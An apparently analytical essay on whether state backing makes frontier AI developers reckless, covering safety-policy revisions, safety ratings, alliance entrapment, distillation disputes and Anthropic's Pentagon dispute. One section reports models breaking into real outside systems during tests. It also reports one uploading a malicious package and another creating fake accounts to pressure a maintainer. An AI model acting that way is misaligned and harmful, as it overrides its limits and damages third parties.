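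In the 8 July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, unless it loses its lead first. The second is when all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, in which case Anthropic will wait until its own are at least as good. A model counts as "highly capable" only if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI is doubling the pace of AI progress.

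Anthropic's promise about a lead makes the lead effect part of company policy. The policy would require Anthropic to be more careful if government help put it far ahead, but the promise would not apply if the government helped several developers equally.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the revision. First, test results were ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. Second, American politics had moved towards competitiveness and away from safety rules. Third, some safeguards were probably more than any single company could implement. For example, RAND's highest security standard is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

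Anthropic did not include protection from losses among these reasons. It complained that the government was doing too little to make rules and help with security. But a company would be unlikely to announce that it was taking less care because it expected a rescue, so Anthropic's silence on the point is weak evidence.

Within about a week of the revision, the Defense Department had cut its use of Anthropic's model, Claude, and labelled the company a supply chain risk, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*. Anthropic therefore weakened its commitments during a dispute with a large government customer, when it had less reason than before to count on the government's goodwill. Government pressure does not explain the revision well either, because the dispute concerned limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, which Anthropic refused to drop.

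If protection had been making Anthropic careless, losing the Pentagon's business should have made it more careful. Anthropic's four later revisions, from April to July 2026, provide only slight support for this, and none restored the old promise. One made clear that Anthropic might pause even in situations its promises did not cover, but Anthropic described that revision as mostly clarification. Another let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, request outside reviews of its risk reports. A third reduced the number of employees entitled to read those reports in full.

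It is also unclear how much risk the February revision added. Williams and Freund worry that it makes Anthropic more likely to release a model whose risks are unacceptable. But they note that the company did not lower any existing safeguard, and they had doubted that it would ever really pause. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a danger threshold, since doing so would have triggered costly safeguards. The revision is therefore better evidence of what Anthropic might do with a future model than of risks it has already taken.

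### Competitor clauses before the backing

From the start, in 2023, Anthropic's promise allowed weaker safeguards in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 the company broadened this exception so that it could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections.

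OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of a line saying that OpenAI might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before making any adjustment, OpenAI would confirm that the risks had changed, publicly admit the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

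GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* finds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all indicate that they consider how much risk a model adds to what competitors' models already pose. Suppose one developer's model refuses 95 per cent of dangerous requests, and an equally capable competitor's refuses only 60 per cent. Many people refused by the stricter model can get help from the laxer one, so the stricter developer could relax its safeguards without adding much harm. If every developer reasons like this, one company's lapse can lower standards throughout the industry, even if nobody expects government help. GovAI adds that companies may not know enough about their competitors' safeguards to make the comparison credibly.

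Competition explains the timing of these clauses better than government protection does. Anthropic broadened its exception nine months before the Pentagon's awards of July 2025, and before Donald Trump's second term began. OpenAI added its clause three months before those awards and almost seven months before its "backstop" remark. OpenAI might have expected government support by then, since it had asked for loans and tax credits in March 2025. But protection could explain Anthropic's change only if the company already expected it by the autumn of 2024, when there were far fewer signs of it.

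Developers with similar backing have also moved in different directions. Google, like OpenAI, won a Pentagon award in July 2025 and has agreed to supply classified networks. In April 2026 its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, revised its safety framework. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* judges the new version better overall, partly because it adds another set of abilities to track and raises a security standard. The analysis also finds the governance section thin and says the framework leaves the company largely to judge itself.

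Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that an unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had also concluded that another system, Astra, might have reached a critical level of ability in cybersecurity. After the breach, OpenAI announced several changes to its safety practices and began rewriting its main safety framework. The breach shows that OpenAI had taken a real risk, but it doesn't show why. OpenAI's response suggests that it still expected another such incident to harm it, if only by damaging its reputation.

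### Backing compared with safety ratings

If protection made developers careless, the best-protected ones should have the worst safety records. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) allows a rough comparison. Seven outside experts used evidence collected up to 3 June 2026 to grade nine developers on 37 indicators, ranging from tests for dangerous abilities to whistleblower protection. The top grade corresponds to a score of 4.3.

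| Developer | Known American or other state backing | Grade, December 2025 | Grade, July 2026 | Score, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pentagon award in July 2025; lost the Pentagon's business in early 2026 | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Pentagon award in July 2025; deal for classified networks around the end of February 2026 | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Pentagon award to Google in July 2025; classified networks from May 2026 | C | C | 2.01 |
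| Meta | Not among the Pentagon's choices in July 2025 or May 2026 | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (China) | Unclear | D | D− | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud (China) | Unclear | D− | D− | 0.87 |
| xAI | Pentagon award in July 2025 | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek (China) | Official praise; other support unclear | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral (France) | The usual candidate for a European champion | Not rated | F | 0.33 |

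The four developers that won Pentagon awards in July 2025 average 1.90, and the other five average 0.77. Only four of the 126 ways to choose four developers from these nine give an average of 1.90 or more, so chance is an unlikely explanation. At face value, the developers with American government contracts are safer.

That does not show that the contracts made them careful. The Pentagon may have chosen companies that were already well run, or large American companies may have more money for safety work. Meta is the only American developer in the index that did not win an award, so a comparison among American developers has only one company without an award. And if leading American developers have an implicit guarantee, Meta may believe that it has one too.

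Secrecy may also explain part of the gap. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, the four lowest-ranked developers, did not answer the institute's survey. The experts may have marked them down for carelessness, for saying little about their precautions, or both.

Some of the low scorers also release open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises this approach, and argued that letting outsiders inspect a model is itself a safeguard. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that open models also fared worst in a separate tracker of how models behave as autonomous agents. The difference may therefore be real, but its cause could be openness rather than state backing.

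The institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, and several of its experts share its concerns. This probably lowers all the grades more than it changes the companies' ranking. The 2026 edition could change the ranking, however, because it added an indicator for military use, and a developer can now lose marks for selling to armed forces. A comparison of grades before and after a defence contract would therefore partly measure the contract itself.

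The changes in grades show no pattern either. Between December 2025 and July 2026, grades fell for two of the four Pentagon award winners and stayed the same for the other two. Among the four other developers with earlier grades, grades fell for two, stayed the same for one and rose for one. Both sets of grades date from after the awards, so neither shows how careful the companies were before winning them.

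### An experiment on racing

Unlike these ratings, an experiment can change one condition at random and keep the rest the same. In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, pairs of players chose between Safe and Unsafe development in a race that lasted at least five rounds and nine on average. Players could not tell when the race would end. Whoever had advanced further at the end won a prize of 100, and players who tied split it.

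Players earned 1.4 more per round by choosing Unsafe than by choosing Safe, whatever their opponent did. But a player who suffered a setback lost everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that participants would choose Unsafe less often at a maximum risk of 90 per cent than at 60, and that people who were more willing to gamble in a separate test would choose it more often. Neither prediction came true. Unsafe choices were instead associated with falling behind and with the opponent's last move, and participants who began with Unsafe tended to choose it more in later rounds.

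These results are more consistent with pressure from competitors than with a general taste for risk. But Fernández Domingos and Han warn against treating the link as causal, because players' earlier choices partly determined their positions. On average, winners had chosen Unsafe more often than losers, since choosing it is how a player gets ahead.

The experiment did not test emboldenment directly, because no group had protection from losses, but its groups allow a rough comparison. For a player who cares only about average winnings, lowering the maximum chance of a total loss from 90 to 60 per cent is worth as much as having a third of the loss refunded. Participants were no less careful at 60 per cent than at 90. Lowering the maximum from 90 to 10 per cent is like refunding almost nine tenths of the loss. Participants in the 10 per cent group seemed to choose Unsafe more often, but after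 the first round the difference was not statistically significant.

The prize may have been large enough that protection had little effect on players' choices. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds, the maximum risk is 90 per cent and the opponent always chooses Safe. A player who chooses Unsafe just once wins the whole prize of 100 instead of half, with a 10 per cent chance of losing everything. With a maximum risk of 60 per cent, that chance is about 7 per cent. Unsafe is a good bet in both cases, so the lower risk gives a player little reason to choose differently. A frontier developer might also ignore a moderate amount of protection if it expected the winner to take nearly everything.

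The players were volunteers, 44 per cent of them from South Africa. They risked only what they could earn in a short game, and their setbacks hurt nobody else. To test emboldenment itself, researchers could promise a randomly chosen half of the players a partial refund of any loss and see whether those players chose Unsafe more often.

### Cautious buyers and a cautious state

Government contracts may also make developers more careful. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), from CNAS, an American security policy think tank, compares four ways for AI companies to earn money: selling to businesses, to consumers or to governments, or using the models themselves. It concludes that businesses and governments tend to be more averse to risk than consumers, so developers that depend on them should have more reason to invest in safety and security. Consumers often know too little about a product to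 judge its risks, and may not bear the harm it does to others.

This is a reasonable expectation, but CNAS does not test it. CNAS says its paper, which draws on dozens of confidential interviews and other research, makes no direct causal argument about which market structures are better for national security. A buyer may also be cautious about some risks and not others. An army needs a model that does not leak secrets or fail during an operation, but it may want fewer refusals, as the Pentagon did in its dispute with Anthropic.

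Customers also see only the models that developers sell them. CNAS warns that models used inside a company are harder for outsiders to observe and can create risks that governments struggle to manage. The OpenAI model that breached Hugging Face was unreleased, so a careful customer would have had little chance to prevent the breach. CNAS also fears that a government may have less power over a developer that becomes too big to fail, even if the government is its customer.

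Governments have lately been cautious as regulators too. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the American government asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners" at first, to allow time to assess the model's abilities. It had already ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 within days of its release. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in December the White House's task force on superintelligence gave frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors, and describes three bills in Congress that would let the government block dangerous models.

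A developer whose product the government held back within days of its release has some reason to doubt that the government will always take its side. But a government that blocks a dangerous release might still rescue the company after an accident. The interventions therefore make some risks harder to take and may reduce a developer's confidence in the government, but they are not evidence that the developer expects to bear the losses from its own mistakes.

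### Calls to slow down

In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for developers to pace the frontier, which means slowing the growth of AI abilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon supported the idea. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for pacing.

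On their face, AI leaders' calls for a general slowdown are evidence against both optimism and emboldenment. Leaders who thought their models were safe would see little need for a slowdown, and a developer that expected the state to cover its losses would have less reason to give up the gains from speed. The calls fit pressure from competitors better, since a developer that races only because others do would want everyone to slow down together.

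But developers can support a slowdown in public without giving up much. When Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of a pause earlier in 2026, both made it conditional on several well-resourced developers, in the United States, China and elsewhere, stopping at the same time under identical terms that outsiders could verify. The Future of Life Institute points out that no company offered to go first or specified what would start a pause, what would end it or who would decide. Over the same period, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause on their own.

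The institute regards this as part of a wider gap between what developers say and what they do. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and one of its experts, says companies now plan to release systems even when doing so is demonstrably unsafe. A developer's refusal to pause unilaterally could reflect emboldenment, but it could also reflect a sincere belief that a unilateral pause would only help less careful competitors. Anthropic argues in its policy that if one developer stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

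Other critics suspect a commercial motive. Fudenberg and Koh note warnings that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits. Today's leading developers would benefit from a slowdown that made it harder for new companies to catch up, so they would have a selfish reason to ask for one. Under a broad definition, such a slowdown would be state backing, but asking for it would not mean that developers were taking greater risks because of protection they already had.

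### The weakest premise

The fourth premise, that developers take risks because they expect protection, is the weakest. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote competitor clauses into their frameworks before they received most of their known backing, and Anthropic dropped its pause promise while it was losing government support. Both developers cite competitors as the reason for their conditions. The safety ratings do not show that backed developers are less careful. Players in the laboratory race also took risks without any protection.

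The argument also assumes that state backing covers the losses from the risks developers take, but government contracts do not pay for accidents. Managers might still take more risk if they expected a future rescue, but nobody has measured what the managers of frontier developers believe. The claim is more plausible for financial risk, though nobody has shown that OpenAI would have made smaller commitments if it had been certain of no rescue.

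There is better evidence that developers have accepted more risk, since four of them have weakened or dropped promises to pause. But weakening a promise doesn't necessarily mean releasing a dangerous model, and some safeguards have become stronger over the same period. Showing that protection was the cause would require evidence such as internal records that managers considered the chance of a rescue when deciding how long to test a model, or a case where a developer cut its testing after receiving a guarantee while similar competitors without one did not.

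## Entrapment: states drawn into developers' disputes

Careful developers also have disputes with foreign competitors and regulators, and a government can become involved in these disputes even if its backing has not made any developer reckless. Whether that counts as entrapment depends on why the government got involved.

### A test for entrapment

Scholars of alliances often use "entrapment" and "entanglement" interchangeably, but the political scientist Tongfi Kim separated them in 2011. According to Lind (2016), in *Article Review 52*, Kim treats entrapment as entanglement in which an ally's aggressive behaviour drags a state into a conflict.

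A developer has entrapped its government in a dispute only if the government would have stayed out had the developer been foreign. That alone does not establish entrapment, because governments often help their own companies willingly. The dispute must also be against the government's interest, and the developer's conduct must have started it or made it worse.

A test for entrapment has to use the interest the government had at the start of the dispute. Onea (2024), in *How to entrap your protector*, points out that every state has some interest in the outcome by the time it intervenes, since its reputation or its leaders' popularity may be at stake. Onea therefore asks whether the protector would have fought over the original issue without the ally's efforts to drag it in.

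| Kind of involvement | What would point to it |
|---|---|
| Shared interest | The government pursued the same aim before the developer complained |
| Borrowed grievance | The government demands more than the developer wants, or something different |
| Entanglement | The government accepts, for its own developer, a cost it had earlier refused |
| Entrapment | The same, and the developer's conduct started or worsened the dispute |

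An ally can entrap its protector without having been emboldened by it. Onea distinguishes allies that take risks because they assume their protector will help from allies that know their protector is unwilling and try to change its mind. The second kind involves no moral hazard. Onea's example is the Ottoman Empire in 1853, when Russia demanded what amounted to a protectorate over it. The Ottomans could not resist alone, so they deliberately put themselves in danger of defeat and worked to sway British public opinion until Britain joined them. The Crimean War that followed caused 750,000 battle deaths.

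This is a single case, but Onea infers from it that an ally can entrap a protector more easily when its allegiance helps the protector compete with other great powers, and when the protector's commitment is informal, with no settled limits. Frontier developers seem to meet both conditions, so the weak evidence that state backing emboldens AI developers is only partly reassuring about entrapment.

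### American investors and the "empire trap"

Alliances are between states, so government help for companies abroad is a closer precedent. *The Empire Trap* (2013), by the economic historian Noel Maurer, follows American efforts to protect citizens' foreign property from 1893 onwards. Some investors arranged for help in advance. *Empire Lite*, Gulati's review of the book, describes Latin American government bonds that named senior American officials as the judges of any dispute. If the borrower stopped paying, receivers chosen or approved by the United States took over the borrower's tax system and paid the investors out of the revenue.

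However, investors could not get a warship sent just by asking. Gulati notes that American law restricted the use of force overseas, and that officials would probably have had to justify it in reports and get legislators' approval. Influence in Washington therefore mattered a good deal.

In the 1890s a New York company, the San Domingo Improvement Company, took over the Dominican Republic's foreign debt and the collection of its customs duties. The Dominican government ended the arrangement in 1901, and the company complained to the US government. In 1904 arbitrators awarded it payments, and an American agent took charge of the customs house at Puerto Plata to collect them. European creditors objected that the Americans would get their money first. Theodore Roosevelt, who wanted to keep European navies out of the Caribbean, then put the country's customs under American control in 1905. American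 marines occupied the country from 1916 to 1924.

The tie mattered, because Washington would hardly have pressed a Dutch company's claim in this way. The company's dispute also led to a much larger commitment than anyone had planned in 1901. But Roosevelt had his own strategic reason to act, and European creditors might have given him cause even without the company. I would call the case entanglement with a large element of shared interest.

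Maurer argues that such interventions were easy for the government at first, but that each one tied American policy more closely to investors' goals and made it harder to refuse the next. American governments kept using sanctions and covert action into the 1970s to help companies whose property foreign states had seized, even as the strategic risks grew. The companies nearly always got back at least the market value of what they had lost, but the government rarely managed to make foreign property safe without its continued involvement.

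Gulati compares the gunboats to a bailout, because taxpayers paid to rescue people who had chosen a risky investment. An investor who lends $1 million abroad earns high interest in return for accepting the risk of default. If a naval expedition costing $3 million recovers the money, the investor keeps the high interest and loses nothing, while taxpayers spend three times the amount of the loan. The investor has $1 million at stake and will write to Congress about it, but the expedition costs each of 100 million people only three cents, so few of them will write.

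According to Maurer, international arbitration eventually gave presidents an acceptable excuse to stay out of investors' disputes, since they could send an aggrieved investor to a tribunal. An American developer with a complaint against a Chinese competitor has no such tribunal, because the two countries have no investment treaty, so it can either sue or ask its government for help.

### Beckley's objection

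Governments that seem trapped may be doing what they wanted to do anyway. *The Myth of Entangling Alliances* (Beckley, 2015) examines every American military conflict since 1948, a period in which the United States had more than 60 formal allies. Only five episodes looked like entanglement: two crises in the Taiwan Strait, the Vietnam War, and the interventions in Bosnia and Kosovo. Even in these, the United States had other strong motives, limited its support, or held its allies back. In most conflicts the United States and its allies wanted the same thing, and American officials often had to persuade reluctant allies to join.

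Beckley blames American overreach on "self-entrapment", the political scientist Richard Betts's term for when leaders define the national interest too broadly, exaggerate foreign threats and underestimate the losses from acting on them. This suggests that a government quarrelling with China or Europe over an AI developer's complaint may have sought the dispute rather than been drawn into it by the developer.

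Lind replies that Beckley defines entanglement so narrowly that he may miss it. Keeping an alliance can become a national interest, and a state that fights to protect its credibility with allies then appears to be acting for its own reasons. Beckley's data cover 188 military disputes from 1948 to 2010. He looked closely at only the 18 that made up his five episodes, which are under 10 per cent of the total but include Vietnam. The other 170 include the Korean War, although the National Security Council argued in 1950 that failing to act would damage American alliances.

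Entrapment is even harder to identify in AI. Once a government has declared its developers' lead a national interest, any dispute that threatens the lead is by definition the government's concern, so it could never count as entrapment. The only way to solve this problem is to compare what officials do for a developer with what they were already trying to do before the developer complained.

Lind also observes that a study of disputes the United States joined leaves out those in which an ally fought without it. Public evidence on AI probably has the same bias, since a developer's complaint gets far more attention if a president takes it up. States can refuse to be drawn in. Peh, Park and Paik (2026), in *Navigating the Twin Risks in Alliance Security Dilemma*, cite Kim's later argument that strong states usually have the means to prevent or escape entrapment, and that they worry about it mainly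 because they have little fear of abandonment. They can also restrain their allies, though RAND found that American attempts to do so with military and economic aid had mixed results.

Banka quotes Beckley's view that the most dangerous allies are strong enough to start a war but too weak to finish it alone. A frontier developer is in roughly that position when it accuses a large Chinese company or defies the European Commission.

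### The distillation quarrel

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This can be much cheaper than developing the same abilities independently, and companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller versions. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model, which OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of use restrict.

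The developers complained first. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had seen signs that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

In September 2026 three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), took up the complaint in a joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns. They accused the same three companies, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, of extracting billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) since at least late 2024. The companies allegedly shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers and used a grey market of proxies, known as "transfer stations", to get round geographic limits. The agencies also listed which American models each company had targeted (Stan, 2026).

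The agencies added that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. This claim turned a breach of contract between companies into a matter between states. Reuters reported in November 2026, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...*, that Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique during diplomatic talks in July. The agencies partly agree, calling distillation "legitimate and useful" in itself, but they object to the scale of the campaigns, the evasion of safeguards and the unauthorised access.

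American agencies would have had little reason to issue such a warning for a French developer, so their tie to the companies matters. But the United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, more than two years before OpenAI complained about DeepSeek. The government was already trying to keep Chinese AI behind, and the agencies describe distillation as a threat to American technological leadership, so this looks much more like a shared interest than entrapment.

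Officials may still have overestimated the threat. One American official told Reuters that Washington regards distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. American developers have a motive to prefer the first explanation, because being copied is less embarrassing than being caught up with through a rival's own work. Much of the evidence is also likely to be in the developers' own records of who used their models, so the government depends partly on their account.

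So far the commitment is small. The agencies issued an advisory that warned organisations and recommended protective measures but imposed no penalties. However, Onea describes entrapment as a gradual process in which each increase in support makes the next one easier to justify. If Washington imposed sanctions on Alibaba and China responded by withholding minerals that American factories need, the US government would face consequences well beyond any it had accepted when OpenAI first complained.

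Government help could also make developers guard their models less. For example, if checking customers' identities would cost a developer $30 million a year and prevent copying that would cost it $50 million, the checks are worth making. But if the developer expects diplomatic pressure to stop half of the copying anyway, the checks would prevent only $25 million of losses, so it will drop them. The other half then continues, so the developer has more copying to complain about.

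### American pressure on European rules

On 21 February 2025 Donald Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs on countries whose digital taxes, fines or regulations burdened American companies. He also told the trade representative's office to create a process for companies to report foreign rules that harmed them disproportionately. Like the old bond contracts, this process gave companies a regular way to seek their government's help.

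Many of the disputes that followed concerned taxes and online platforms, which affect Google and Meta mainly through their advertising and social networks. The clearest case involving AI models was the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. The American mission in Brussels wrote to the European Commission in April 2025 to oppose the draft. But when the code was finished that summer, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to sign it. xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

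If the developers had drawn their government into this dispute, most of them would presumably not have signed the code. The government went further than they did, which suggests that it had its own objection to European regulation and used their grievance to press it. The signatures are not conclusive, though, because a company can sign a document to stay on good terms with a regulator and still be pleased that someone else is attacking it.

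The dispute over X, Elon Musk's social network, comes closer to entrapment. The developer xAI bought X in March 2025, and that December the European Commission fined X €120 million for breaking the Digital Services Act, partly by misleading users about which accounts were verified. Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, called the fine an attack on all American technology platforms. Later that month the State Department barred five Europeans from the United States, including Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the law.

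Washington raised no similar objection when Ireland's data protection regulator fined the Chinese-owned network TikTok €530 million in May 2025. The comparison is rough, because the fine was partly for sending Europeans' data to China, a practice American officials also dislike. Even so, it is hard to believe that they would have barred a former commissioner to defend a Chinese company.

The rest of the test gives less support to entrapment. The Commission opened its case against X in December 2023 and announced preliminary findings in July 2024, before Trump's second term, so X's original decision to break the rules was not based on an expectation that this administration would protect it. The administration also had its own quarrel with European speech laws, which Vice President JD Vance had attacked in Munich in February 2025, and the case against X gave officials a good occasion for a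 fight they already wanted.

The dispute could still cost far more than the fine. The United States exported about $370 billion of goods to the European Union in 2024. If the dispute reduced that by even 0.1 per cent, exporters would lose $370 million in sales, more than twice X's fine. Those exporters include farmers and machine makers who have no stake in how X labels its accounts.

### Models that broke into other companies' systems

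A developer can also create a dispute by accident. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic described four cases in which its models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had also hacked another company during a test, and *The Indian Express* reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems. OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face happened in the same period.

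The known victims were companies and users of shared software. The developers themselves answered for the intrusions, and no foreign government is known to have held Washington responsible. International law partly supports this division of blame, since a state is not normally responsible for a private company's actions unless it directs or controls the company. But a state may be responsible if it knew of a danger to another state and did nothing to prevent it.

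The British government did have to explain an incident involving a developer's model. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, which is part of that government, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and its cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute published its findings in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) and said that no harm had resulted. Britain was responsible for a test it had run itself on an American company's model, and was not rescuing a national champion.

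A worse accident might meet every condition for entrapment. If an American developer's model broke into a Chinese bank during a test, Beijing might not believe it was a test, especially if the same developer supplied the Pentagon's classified networks. Washington would have to answer for an intrusion it had not ordered and did not want, and it would not have this problem if the developer were Japanese. Kim's definition requires the ally to behave aggressively. An accident is not aggressive behaviour, but running a hacking test with a live internet connection is at least a risky choice. This could all happen without lobbying, so a government that had learned to ignore developers' complaints would be just as exposed.

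### Data centres as targets

Developers' data centres abroad could also draw a government into a dispute. American companies have put data centres in the Persian Gulf region, and OpenAI and its partners announced a very large one in Abu Dhabi in May 2025. Although an attack on such a site would take place on foreign soil, the US government might feel obliged to respond if the models inside mattered to its economy or armed forces.

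In early March 2026, during the war with Iran, Amazon Web Services said that drones had directly struck two of its facilities in the United Arab Emirates, and that a strike close to another in Bahrain had damaged it. These attacks were not a case of entrapment, because the United States and Israel had already begun the war on 28 February. If anything, the company was harmed as a result of its government's decision to go to war.

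To count as entrapment, a strike on a data centre would have to lead to a military response that the government would otherwise have avoided. The developer would also have to bear some responsibility, perhaps by building in a dangerous place because it expected American protection. A company might save $500 million on electricity by choosing the more exposed of two sites. It would count the full saving but leave out most of the cost of the warships and missile defences needed to protect the site.

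### When the state draws in the developer

A stronger ally can also entrap a weaker one. Onea calls this "reverse entrapment" and cites the 1968 invasion of Czechoslovakia, in which the Soviet Union brought along its Warsaw Pact allies. The weaker ally may join to win favour or avoid punishment.

Peh and colleagues study how South Korea dealt with the danger of entrapment in three nuclear crises between the United States and North Korea. South Korea consulted the United States, sought support from other countries and offered inducements to North Korea, while trying not to look disloyal to its ally. The American developers that signed the European code did something similar on a smaller scale, by settling with a regulator that their own government was still criticising.

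The French developer Mistral had less choice, because it stood to lose American business over the European Commission's fine on X, a decision it had no part in. In December 2025, shortly after the fine, the Office of the US Trade Representative threatened to restrict European service companies or impose fees on them if Europe kept enforcing its digital rules, and it named Mistral among the possible targets.

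## Abandonment: developers who withhold service or move away

In Snyder's dilemma, a government that stays out of a developer's quarrels lowers its risk of entrapment but also gives the developer less reason to stay. A developer could abandon the government, in Snyder's sense, by refusing one use of its model while continuing to supply the rest, by cutting off service altogether, or by relocating so that its people and technology come under another government.

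SpaceX, which now supplies AI to the Pentagon's classified networks, has refused a government's request to use one of its other products and threatened to withdraw another. In September 2022, Ukrainian officials asked it to switch on its Starlink satellite internet near Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, for a drone attack on Russian ships. Elon Musk refused, and later said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. In June 2025, after Donald Trump threatened to cancel Musk's government contracts, Musk announced that SpaceX would retire Dragon, the only American spacecraft then carrying crews to the International Space Station. He withdrew the threat within hours.

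A refusal does the least harm when the government hears of it early. In June 2018, after protests by its employees, Google said it would not renew its contract for Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. The contract still had months to run, and the Pentagon found other suppliers. A refusal in the middle of an operation could do far more damage, and cutting off service entirely stops every use at once. Relocation may not interrupt service at first, because a developer can sell to its old government from abroad, but that government loses much of its power to inspect the developer or give it orders.

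### Exit, voice and hold-up

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished between leaving a disappointing partner (exit) and staying to try to change things through complaint or negotiation (voice). A credible threat to leave makes a complaint more persuasive, but when leaving is easy, the people who would have complained may leave instead. Hirschman's example was the Nigerian railway, which stayed bad even after lorries took much of its traffic. The treasury covered its losses, so its managers worried little about losing customers, and the customers most likely to complain had already switched to lorries.

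A developer uses voice when it argues over contract terms, and exit when it withdraws a model or moves. Its government can likewise negotiate or buy from someone else. A government with many suppliers can exit easily, so it has less reason to listen to any one developer's objections, even good ones.

Dependence makes exit expensive and creates an opening for hold-up, which means exploiting a partner who has come to depend on you. Suppose a ministry is renewing a one-year contract for a model. Let p′ be the price of the best alternative, q the extra value of the current model, and S the cost of switching. The ministry will stay with its current developer as long as the price p satisfies

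p ≤ p′ + q + S

If an alternative model would cost a ministry $100 million, the current model is worth $10 million more, and switching would cost $30 million in new software and security tests, the current developer can charge up to $140 million. Of the extra $40 million, $10 million pays for a better model. The other $30 million is hold-up, because the developer could not have demanded it before the ministry built its systems around the model. The developer might also demand contract terms instead of money, such as a say in how the ministry uses the model.

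Hold-up can hurt the developer too. If the developer has spent $40 million on a version that only the ministry can use, it may accept a worse deal rather than lose the whole investment.

Economists dispute the textbook case of hold-up. In 1919 General Motors agreed to buy nearly all its closed car bodies from Fisher Body for ten years. Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian argued in 1978 that Fisher exploited this dependence by refusing to build factories near General Motors' own, until General Motors bought the rest of the company in 1926. Ronald Coase later examined the records and concluded that no hold-up had occurred. Outsiders can easily mistake an ordinary disagreement over terms for hold-up, which also makes Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon hard to judge.

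### Anthropic and the Pentagon

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Its terms let the Pentagon use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations. They always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine chooses and attacks targets by itself. The court found that these limits were purely contractual, since Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used the model or enforce the limits by technical means.

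In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous killing and surveillance. Dario Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. He also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, made an "all lawful uses" clause compulsory in all the department's AI contracts.

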